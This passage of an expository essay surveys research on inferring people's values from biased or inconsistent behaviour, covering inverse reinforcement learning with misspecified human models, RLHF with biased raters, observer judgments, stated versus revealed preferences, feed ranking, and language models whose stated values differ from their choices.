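Real people also may not fit the assumption that both sets share. Someone may plan his savings sensibly and still smoke every night. If we learned a planner from his savings, we would interpret his smoking as a considered choice.

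### When a known failing helps

A failing can help the learner infer a person's values if the learner understands it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead merged normally unless he cared a great deal about speed, in which case he went off the road to overtake.

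The learner's score was its *log loss*, −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Giving the four possible functions equal probability scores ln 4, or 1.386. After watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the learner scored 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. It scored 0.824 with the five-step driver and 0.690 with the three-step driver, which is about as good as narrowing the four possibilities to two.

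Alice's procrastination is informative in the same way. If the learner knows that she is naive and that k = 1, it can infer from her finishing on the last day that R is between 2 and 3. If she had been rational and worked on the first day, the learner would know only that R was more than 1.

Random errors can help too, because how often someone makes them shows how strong their preference is. Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths in small random environments. The learner gained more information from seven of them, each at its best strength, than from perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

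These benefits depend on having the right model. When the learner treated irrational demonstrators as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, if the smoker really would rather abstain, the learner that believed him at first and changed its mind after watching him for ten evenings would have been more accurate had it not watched him.

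This result looks worse than the 96.1% in the grids, largely because the two papers measured different things. A plan can succeed if it leads to the right square, even when the learner is wrong about the other squares. Log loss is very high when a learner is confident in the wrong reward function.

An approximate model was often good enough. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong amount did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even a learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another did better than one that left short-sightedness out. In Alice's case, too, any positive k leads to the conclusion that she cares.

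All of these demonstrators were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that testing people would be difficult because an experimenter would need to know what the participants truly valued to check the learner's answers, and could find out only by making assumptions about the participants' biases.

### How small an error is small enough

Experiments cover only the biases that somebody thought to simulate, so researchers have also looked for general guarantees. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in a model by its *KL divergence* from the real person:

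D = Σₐ π(a) · ln [π(a) / π̂(a)]

Here π(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and π̂(a) is the probability the model predicts for someone with the same values. D is zero when the two are equal for every action. The smoker whose cigarettes do 8 units of harm smokes 80% of the time. A learner that ignores present bias predicts that someone with his values smokes 7% of the time, so D is 1.66. A learner that assumes β = 0.55 predicts 73%, so D is 0.014.

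They prove that the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when D is as small as we like in every situation. The proof applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as turning a steering wheel. Suppose the record contains one exact angle. We can invent a driver who would strongly favour a narrow range of angles around it if he held some extreme value. If the range is narrow enough, his overall behaviour is almost the same as the model predicts, so D stays small. But the recorded angle falls inside the range, so it is strong evidence that he holds the extreme value, and a learner that doesn't know about this quirk will miss that evidence.

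Real people are unlikely to have quirks tailored to the learner's data. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which roughly requires that an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises does not become attractive again as the reward rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't turn him towards vanilla. Under this condition,

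expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average D

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Improving the model then steadily tightens the limit on the error.

The limit can be too loose to be reassuring. For short-sighted people, the paper bounds D using the gap between the true and assumed discount factors. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the bound on D is 20, which an almost useless model could satisfy. The condition also fails in some simple navigation problems.

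The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate ten people playing the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, then gave the learner models of the players that moved gradually from near-perfect play towards this imitation. As the models improved, the error in the inferred location of the landing pad fell, with no sudden failures. However, the players struggled to allow for gravity, which is a lack of skill rather than a temptation, and the learner had to infer only one number.

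### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors do no damage at all. Let f be the planner that the learner assumes and g the person's real one. If the learner recovers the right reward function when its model is correct, apart from harmless differences, then it can safely use f exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R))

for some harmless change t. In other words, the real person must behave as the imagined person would with a harmlessly different reward function.

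They count a change as harmless if it leaves every policy ranked in the same order, and prove that only three kinds of change, alone or combined, always do so. The first multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. The second adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts an equivalent amount when it leaves, allowing for discounting. The third moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

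Misjudging α is harmless by this test because it only multiplies the rewards. Ignoring present bias fails the test because it halves the inferred harm and leaves the pleasure unchanged, which is not one of the changes on the list. The smoker behaves like an unbiased man whose cigarettes give 5.39 of pleasure and do 4 of harm, so ignoring his bias reverses the ranking of smoking and abstaining.

This test does not distinguish small harmful errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove the parts of each function that never affect the ranking of policies, scale what is left to the same size and compare the results. The distance is 0 when two functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in reverse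 order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate also criticise the squared error that Hong and colleagues use. If one learner estimates a cigarette's value at 0.01 and another at −0.01, the squared error between them is tiny, but they give opposite advice. If the estimates are 1 and 100, the error is huge, but the advice is the same. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best and don't establish how often log-concavity holds.

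The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues guarantee a small average error for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their values. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee against every kind of deviation, and nobody disputes that some small deviations are ruinous. The choice of distance also matters. The man's cigarette is worth 0.39, but the learner estimates its value at −0.11. The squared error is modest, while the distance between the two verdicts is 1, the maximum. Squared error suits an assistant that will make a few small decisions for him, and the distance between verdicts suits one that will act on its verdict in every situation it can find.

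How often real people deviate in ways that ruin the inference is an empirical question, and a test with ten people landing a spacecraft doesn't settle it. A learner can't check whether it faces this problem either, because calculating D requires the true reward function.

### Giving less weight to biased raters

Chatbot developers face a version of this problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a learner infers a reward function from their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to earn a high reward. The learner usually models people as noisily rational, with the same α for every comparison. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead lower α for choices that look biased.

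One of their examples is the Linda problem. After reading that Linda is outspoken and concerned with social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the new method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates D_f, the probability that a rater's choice reflects such a bias. The learner then sets

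α = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(θ − D_f)])

where θ is the threshold and k controls how sharply α falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice that is 10% likely to be biased gets an α of 0.98, and one that is 90% likely gets 0.02.

Changing α equally for every choice would change the size of the learner's mistake but not correct it. Suppose three raters pick the biased answer and one picks the correct answer. With α = 1 for all four choices, the learner scores the correct answer 1.10 lower than the biased one. With α = 0.1 for all four, it scores it 11 lower. But if α is 0.1 for the three biased choices and 1 for the correct one, the learner scores the correct answer 1.64 higher.

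Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. Before the extra training, their main chatbot answered 42.4% correctly.

| Biased choices for each sound one | Correct after training with fixed α | Correct after training with adjusted α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A different chatbot improved from 45.8% to 60.0%, and the main one did about as well as before on a separate test of truthfulness. On a smaller set of questions, adjusting α was again much better than holding it constant, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained chatbot was not statistically significant.

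The method works only where the judge can recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed α, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. For each bias, the researchers also needed 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards, and they reversed the verdicts if so. They chose k and θ using questions with known answers. No human rater took part, because the researchers generated the biased choices themselves.

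Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is strong for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer, but the smoker's choices have none, so somebody would have to tell the judge whether Friday's cigarette or Monday's resolution is the biased choice.

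## Whether people agree on how to read someone who fails

When a friend breaks a resolution, people readily judge whether he was weak, insincere or mistaken. A learner could copy these judgments to decide whether a smoker's mistake was resolving to quit on Monday or smoking on Friday. Armstrong's proposals assume that people make such judgments in much the same way, which experiments can test.

### Three experiments with walks to lunch

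Evans and colleagues showed people the same walks they gave their model of temptation. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk, which ends at the doughnut shop, or Beth's detour to the vegetarian cafe. Participants knew the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

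These people agreed, but the experimenters had used the earlier walks to show them what the walker valued, which a learner would have to work out. They only had to explain why she behaved differently this time.

In the second experiment, people saw no earlier walks and didn't know how well informed the walker was. Both the 40 people who explained Beth's walk and the 31 who explained Alice's favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. One person wrote of the walker who passed the nearer doughnut shop, "He did not know there was a closer location." When the researchers sorted the answers into categories, the same three explanations ranked highest for people and for the model.

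The third experiment is the closest to the smoker's case. Fifty people saw the three walks described earlier, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the cafe, and said which the walker preferred. 54% chose the cafe, close to the model's probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of 7 points either way, but if each person answered once, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 68%. If all fifty had guessed at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least 54% choosing the cafe.

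The similarity between 54% and 0.59 is also less impressive than it looks, because if all 50 people had been 59% sure that she preferred the cafe and had named the likelier option, all of them would have said "cafe". They split almost evenly, so two of them picked at random would have disagreed about half the time. The result counts against the idea that everybody equates what a person values with what she chooses most often, but a learner that asked these people which preference to infer would have received conflicting answers.

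People seem to agree on which explanations are worth considering, but much less on which one is right. In the second experiment, few of the written answers gave explanations that the model could not represent.

### The self that observers approve of

Observers may also disagree because they have different values. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's *true self*, the deepest part of their character, in good behaviour than in bad. Their first two studies had 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans after having their plan reviewed.

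Participants read about strangers who had changed and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither. They attributed 68% of changes for the better to the true self, compared with 54% of changes for the worse and 36% of neutral changes, such as switching to a different kind of computer. The gap between changes for the better and for the worse was larger for alcoholism, where 65% attributed recovery to the true self and 35% attributed a decline into drinking to it.

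Most observers would presumably also think the smoker's wish to quit reflects his true self, though many would not. The pattern also had exceptions. When a boss changed for the worse, 59% attributed the change to the boss's true self, compared with 44% when a boss changed for the better.

The observers could be right about drinkers, since many people who drink too much want to stop. The second study is harder to explain this way. It described some changes towards values that liberals tend to favour, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and others towards values that conservatives tend to favour, such as an atheist becoming religious. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change showed the person's true self emerging.

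| Direction of change | Rating by 414 liberals | Rating by 218 conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Towards conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

Both groups read the same descriptions, so the difference between their ratings must come from the observers. This difference was smaller for the liberal changes, perhaps because these included a greedy person becoming generous, which few conservatives would regret. The political pattern was much stronger than in the original 2014 study. Liberals' ratings of the two kinds of change differed by 0.83 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 in the original.

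All of these strangers had changed, whereas the smoker is in conflict. The third study in the 2014 paper looked at people in conflict, such as a Christian man who is attracted to men and believes that this is wrong. Observers tended to identify his true self with whichever side they approved of. This result is the most relevant to a learner but also the least tested. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the study, partly because it involved religion, and FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self* lists no other replication of the paper.

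*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects the habit with judgments about what a person values and whether he has shown weakness of will. A learner would want to ask people about both. If it asks whether a lapse was weakness, their answers may partly reflect whether they think the lapse was bad.

However, *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits* reports that people do not always think moral excellence brings someone closest to their true self. The preprint includes four preregistered studies with 2,911 participants.

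Approval could even have influenced the judgments about lunch. Some of the 27 people who said that the walker preferred the cafe may have reasoned about temptation, while others may have approved more of vegetables than of doughnuts. An experimenter could test this by swapping the two restaurants on the map, so that the walker eats at the cafe twice and makes one long detour to reach a doughnut shop. Under the model, she would then probably prefer doughnuts. Observers who still said "cafe" would be relying on their own opinion of the food rather than on her behavior.

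### Children and an adult who keeps the money

Adults may have learned to excuse or condemn hypocrites, so it is useful to know how children interpret them. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Bryan, 1968) describes an experiment on how inconsistent adults affect children's generosity, a subject Bryan continued to study with Nancy Walbek in 1970. Each of the 91 children saw an adult either donate gift certificates to the needy or refuse to.

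Later work suggests that children's giving depends more on what they see others do than on what they are told. Rowcliffe's *115 Children & Generosity* summarises a study by J. Rushton of 140 children aged 7 to 11. Children who saw somebody donate money to charity were more likely to donate, and preaching about donating had less effect.

Children can copy an adult without forming a view of the adult's values. A child who hears an adult praise giving and then sees him keep his winnings may conclude that he doesn't care about the poor, that he cares but couldn't resist, or that keeping the money is allowed. She might keep her own winnings in all three cases. To find out how she reads him, an experimenter could ask her whether he would be pleased if somebody put his winnings in the charity box for him. She should say yes if she thinks he was weak and no if she thinks he was insincere.

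### Language models as readers of people

A learner could also take its assumptions from a language model, which has been trained on a vast amount of what people write about each other. Horter and colleagues used one as their judge to spot biased choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on both predicting people's choices from what they want and inferring what they want from their choices.

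For the first half, they used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $12. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with this rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

GPT-4 Turbo, the model that predicted people best, predicted that they would follow the rule much more closely than they did. When it answered immediately, its predictions correlated 0.41 with the rule and 0.60 with people's choices. When it reasoned step by step first, the correlation with the rule rose to 0.93, but the correlation with people's choices rose only to 0.64, and its average squared error increased slightly. Most of the extra reasoning went into working out what a rational person would do. The predictions of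 GPT-4o, a related model, were closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

The other half of the test used an experiment by Jern and colleagues. People saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking sweet X instead of both A and B suggests a stronger liking for X than taking it instead of A alone. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a learner that assumes noisy rationality. So people read others as nearly rational in this task, although the gambles show that people choose irregularly.

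The language models interpreted the choices much as people did. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's. When electric shocks replaced sweets, people's rankings departed further from the rational ones. GPT-4o's rankings partly shifted in the same way, correlating at 0.87 with people's and at most 0.74 with the rational ones.

These models matched what other people would infer well, but matched what people had really done less well. Agreement with human observers is therefore weak evidence that a model reads people correctly. The people who explained Alice's walk show that observers can stop assuming someone is rational when they know her values and see a doughnut shop on the way. Nothing about the sweets suggested temptation, so that case does not show whether a model would do the same for a smoker.

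Newer models also tend to choose rationally themselves. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found their decisions generally consistent with expected utility. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning moved models towards maximising value, with little of the usual human aversion to losses. Its attempts to add emotion could produce exaggerated behaviour, as when models primed with mild fear never gambled. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, models that chose rationally when asked to simulate people also expected people to choose rationally. But the newer results concern the models' own choices, so they don't show how those models would interpret someone else's lapse.

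### What agreement would settle

Agreement on which explanations are worth considering would by itself help a learner. Neither Alice's behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations rules out that she hates everything she eats and always chooses what she hates. Observers rarely offer explanations like this, and a learner could rely on their judgment here whatever the observers think of doughnuts, because both liberals and conservatives assume that people usually try to get what they want.

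Telling weakness from indifference is harder, because observers may answer according to whether they approve of the behavior. Suppose 80% of observers say a reluctant smoker would rather abstain, and 60% say the same of a contented smoker because they disapprove of smoking. A learner that follows the majority will conclude that both smokers want to quit. One observer's answer about the contented smoker has a 60% chance of being wrong, and the majority answer of 101 independent observers has about a 98% chance.

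The answers still contain information, since 80% is more than 60%. But to interpret a particular percentage, the learner would need data on how observers judge smokers whose values are already established, and establishing smokers' values was the original problem.

Asking observers who disagree about whether the conduct is wrong could help show whether disapproval shapes their answers. If people who see nothing wrong with smoking also say that a smoker would rather stop, disapproval can't be the reason they say so. This check would be easy for politics but difficult for smoking, since few people approve of smoking. Contented smokers could serve as observers, but they might assume that other smokers are contented too.

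Armstrong could reply that there is no hidden fact for observers to miss, so their agreement would settle the matter wherever it existed. But observers sometimes disagree, as they did about the strangers who changed their politics. The same man would then have one set of values if liberals judged him and another if conservatives did, and someone would have to choose the judges.

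## Whether stated values improve on observed choices

A learner can also ask the smoker himself what he values. He knows more about his cravings and regrets than any observer does, though he may want to make a good impression. To use his answer, the learner needs a way to weigh it against what he does in the evenings.

### A statement as another choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a statement as one more choice, which a person makes from among the things he could have said. The learner has to specify what those options were and what conduct each one stands for. "I would rather not smoke", for example, stands for an evening without cigarettes. The noisily rational rule then applies to words as it does to deeds:

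P(c) ∝ exp(α · R(ψ(c)))

Here c is the option he picks and ψ(c) is the conduct it stands for. If a statement fits several kinds of conduct, the rule uses their average reward.

The same rule applies to many other signals. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so he probably preferred a motionless robot to whatever it was about to do. The learner can also interpret words by considering what else the person could have said. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have said so. A smoker who asks his assistant to order at most five cigarettes a day probably wants some, because he could have asked for none.

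To combine several signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, and each signal has its own α. Suppose the learner again considers only two reward functions, one that values abstaining 1.39 more than smoking and one that values it 1.39 less, and starts from even odds. It uses αₑ for the smoker's evenings and α_w for his words. If he smokes on eight evenings out of ten and says once that he would rather abstain, then

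odds that he would rather abstain = 4^(α_w − 6αₑ)

| Trust in his evenings (αₑ) | Trust in his words (α_w) | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,024 to 1 that he prefers to smoke |
| 1 | 6 | Even odds |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.7 to 1 that he would rather abstain |
| 0 | 1 | 4 to 1 that he would rather abstain |

The smoker's behaviour is the same in every row, so the learner's conclusion depends entirely on how reliable it assumes his words and his behaviour to be. For his words to balance ten evenings of behaviour, the learner must assume that he would misstate his preference only about once in 4,000 times. It can't set these two reliabilities by checking which source is more consistent, because he smokes on most evenings and probably also says he wants to stop whenever anyone asks.

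A single α also can't represent flattery. In one population described earlier, 90% of the people who hold a value profess it, and 60% of the people who don't hold it profess it too. If errors were random, that second figure would be below 50%. The rule can reproduce both figures if α is 0.65 and professing the value adds a bonus of 1.3 to the exponent, whether or not the person holds it. The bonus represents approval, which biases what people say much as craving biases what the smoker does.

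Stated values are most useful when their biases differ from those of observed choices. A smoker's craving on Friday evening doesn't affect what he says on Monday morning, and his wish for his doctor's approval doesn't affect what he does alone at home. The learner can therefore be fairly confident about his values if the two sources agree, but if they disagree, it has to know which bias is larger.

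A learner can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later.

### Thirteen lotteries and a written instruction

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, directly compared people's written instructions with their choices. Their 267 American participants each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They had at least a minute to write, and their choices were still on the screen. Later they made 13 more choices between new pairs.

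Two agents, both built on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict these later choices. One received the participant's first 13 choices, and the other received the participant's written instructions. Participants could win money from the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write clear instructions.

| What the predictor had | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
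| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| A description Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, using a standard economic model | 75% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is statistically significant but small. It may be better to compare both figures with the 65% that Claude achieved knowing nothing about the person. The choices added nine points to that baseline, and the instructions added six. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, unless the choices came from easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better.

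Ellis and Huang think the instructions did worse because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. The participants wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 and predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. Writing a useful description seems to take some skill even for a language model, since GPT-5.4's descriptions did no better than the participants' own when the researchers repeated the analysis with that model.

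The agent that saw choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent that saw instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Each time a participant contradicted expected utility theory, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the agent that saw instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent that saw choices.

Participants also chose which agent would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% chose the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than half (p = 0.133). Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. A learner therefore can't find out how far to trust what people say by asking them.

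The two agents disagreed about a quarter of the time. Since each pair had only two lotteries, one agent must have been right each time, and the three-point difference in accuracy implies that the agent given choices was right in about 56% of these cases. Ellis and Huang then gave a single agent both kinds of information. When the instructions and choices conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, a difference Ellis and Huang attribute to training. So two assistants given the same instructions and the same record of choices may weigh them differently, in ways the user didn't choose.

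### What later choices can measure

In this experiment, a prediction counted as correct if it matched what the person later chose. That is a natural test of whether an agent can choose lotteries on someone's behalf. But it can't show whether stated values are truer than the values people act on, because it uses their later choices as the standard of truth.

On the same test, an agent that had observed the smoker in the evenings would be right 80% of the time, and one that knew only that he said he wanted to stop would be right 20% of the time. These scores would be the same regardless of which agent had understood what he wants.

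The problem can arise even with lotteries. Someone might write down the principle that convinced Savage to change his mind, then go on choosing as Savage did at first. That principle would predict his choices badly, but he might still endorse it after thinking it over. Ellis and Huang leave for future research cases where people show present bias or want to look good, and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

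An experimenter could instead show participants the lotteries each agent had picked and ask which set they would keep. This would better test what people endorse, although their answers would depend on when the experimenter asked. The smoker, for example, would probably keep one agent's decisions if asked on Monday and the other's if asked on Friday.

### When people use something more and benefit less

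Social media companies face the smoker's problem on a huge scale, because they mostly learn what people want from what they click on and watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could refill the bowl because the guest evidently likes crisps, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away.

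They model a user as having an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". The user looks at a series of posts. Each is worth v on average to system 2 while he is still interested, and he gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time. After each post he remains interested with probability q, so he enjoys 1/(1 − q) posts on average. But each post also has a probability p of triggering system 1, in which case he goes on to the next post automatically, even if he has had enough. This adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, which give him nothing and take up his time. If he visits at all, then

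posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1.

| Chance that he is still interested (q) | Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A platform that sees him go from two posts to four can't tell whether his benefit has doubled or disappeared. If it keeps raising p, his use will grow until p reaches 2/3. Beyond that he expects a visit to leave him worse off, so he stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts. The platform in their model aims only to benefit its users, but it goes wrong because it treats use as a sign of benefit.

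Posts that trigger impulses can benefit the user. If q = 1/2 and such posts are more valuable, so that v = 2 + 2p, his benefit rises from 2 to a peak of 3 at p = 1/2. But the number of posts he views keeps rising until p is about 0.84, by which point his benefit has fallen to zero.

Asking users whether their time was well spent could distinguish a man who views three posts and gets a value of 1 from them from a man who views three and gets 3. The platform might not need many answers, because it could apply what it learned about one kind of post to other users. It could also give more weight to whether people come back, since system 2 decides whether to open the app, much as the smoker chooses on Monday, when the cigarettes are out of reach.

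All this assumes that system 2 holds the user's real preferences, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues state explicitly. It is a normative assumption, like the decision to treat undiscounted utility as what a person values. It is a smaller assumption for people who regret an evening of scrolling than for people who enjoyed it.

### Ranking posts by what people say

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply to, share or linger on them. Users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted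 to see tweets like it.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, so the ranking reflected what they wanted to some extent. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's, although Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

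Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each user from the ten or so tweets that the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The list also contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side, so a learner that relied on these users' stated preferences would mainly reduce the hostility aimed at their own side.

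When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the list contained much less hostility towards opponents without showing users more tweets from their own side. This was a simulation using about 20 tweets per person, half of them originally chosen by the algorithm. Users might welcome civil tweets from opponents if the list included any.

People may also answer differently when asked about a whole feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. They screened out people whose choices matched their stated preferences, which removed only four of 38 otherwise eligible people. The 20 who completed the study said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable sources. When asked to build a feed for an invented person, they favoured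 accuracy and diversity.

Someone who wants a diverse feed in general might still say no to each post from the other side, so his statements would conflict with each other as well as with his behaviour. As with the man who ranked strangers' days, people who build a feed for somebody else may only show what they think others ought to read.

Live tests suggest that using people's stated satisfaction to rank videos needn't reduce viewing. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a week-long trial on about 5% of a short-video platform's main traffic. Adding questionnaire answers to the ranking raised satisfaction on later questionnaires and also increased watch time. This is consistent with the platform recommending better videos, not just ones that are harder to stop watching.

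*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports a second week-long trial, of a ranking intended to correct for bias in the satisfaction data. People watched more, returned more and pressed "like" more often. The paper concludes that the ranking now fits users' true satisfaction better, but all three measures are of behaviour. In the model of crisps and impulses, people can watch more and benefit less, and a week is probably too short to see whether they give up in disgust.

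Ranking posts by their effect on society is another approach, and users may not enjoy the result. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 American election. It reports that these alternative rankings can reduce polarisation without reducing engagement, but their users reported more negative experiences and no change in well-being.

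A feed can also change the values a platform is trying to learn. In a seven-week experiment on X (formerly Twitter), switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). If a platform first ranks posts by engagement and later asks people what they value, the ranking may have influenced their answers. In that case, agreement between what people say and what they do would be weaker evidence of their values than it seems.

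### Language models that don't act on their stated values

Language models can also be demonstrators, and they show a similar gap. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated priorities among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has exaggerated the results of an experimental drug. Reporting this would be truthful but might deprive dying children of treatment. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the values behind it and used the wins to rank the values. For the stated ranking, they asked the models which value in each pair mattered more.

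The correlation between the stated and acted rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of the time. A correlation of −1 would mean opposite rankings. With only 16 values, a correlation of about 0.5 in either direction could arise by chance, so these figures suggest that the rankings were unrelated rather than reversed. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when they had to act.

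The acted rankings were also more consistent across situations than the stated rankings were across differently worded questions. Chiu and colleagues conclude that a model's choices are a more reliable guide to its values than its statements are. That is probably right for predicting what the model will do. But consistency alone doesn't show which ranking the model would stand by, just as a man's smoking every evening doesn't show that he approves of it.

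Much of the gap may come from forcing models to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models but also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers at least 48% of the time when asked for their stated values. When the researchers dropped the neutral answers and ranked the values by the rest, the correlation with forced choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one model, Llama 3.1 405B. A model with no firm preference between creativity and privacy must still pick one if those are the only options, and a learner that records the answer records mostly noise.

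When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models mostly declined to choose, and the correlation fell instead, to around zero or below. So the same model's choices can seem to match its stated values or depart from them, depending on which answers the researcher allows. The same could be true of people. If a survey only lets the smoker say whether or not he wants to stop, he can't answer "on most days".

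Mahajan and colleagues tested whether a reminder would bring the models' choices closer to their stated values, much as a mirror seemed to make Batson's participants fairer. They showed each model its own ranking of values before giving it the dilemmas. The correlation between ranking and choices rose modestly for a few models but fell for many others, including all the Claude models. A list of 16 ranked values may be too long to apply. The paper cites earlier research in which reminders improved agreement by about 23% with three values, but only 4% with six.

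Models do better when the question concerns a choice they are making. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them, and name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a simple formula to each model's earlier choices, with a weight for each attribute. The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices. In 61% of cases, the model named the same attribute that the formula identified as decisive, compared with the 25% expected from naming attributes at random.

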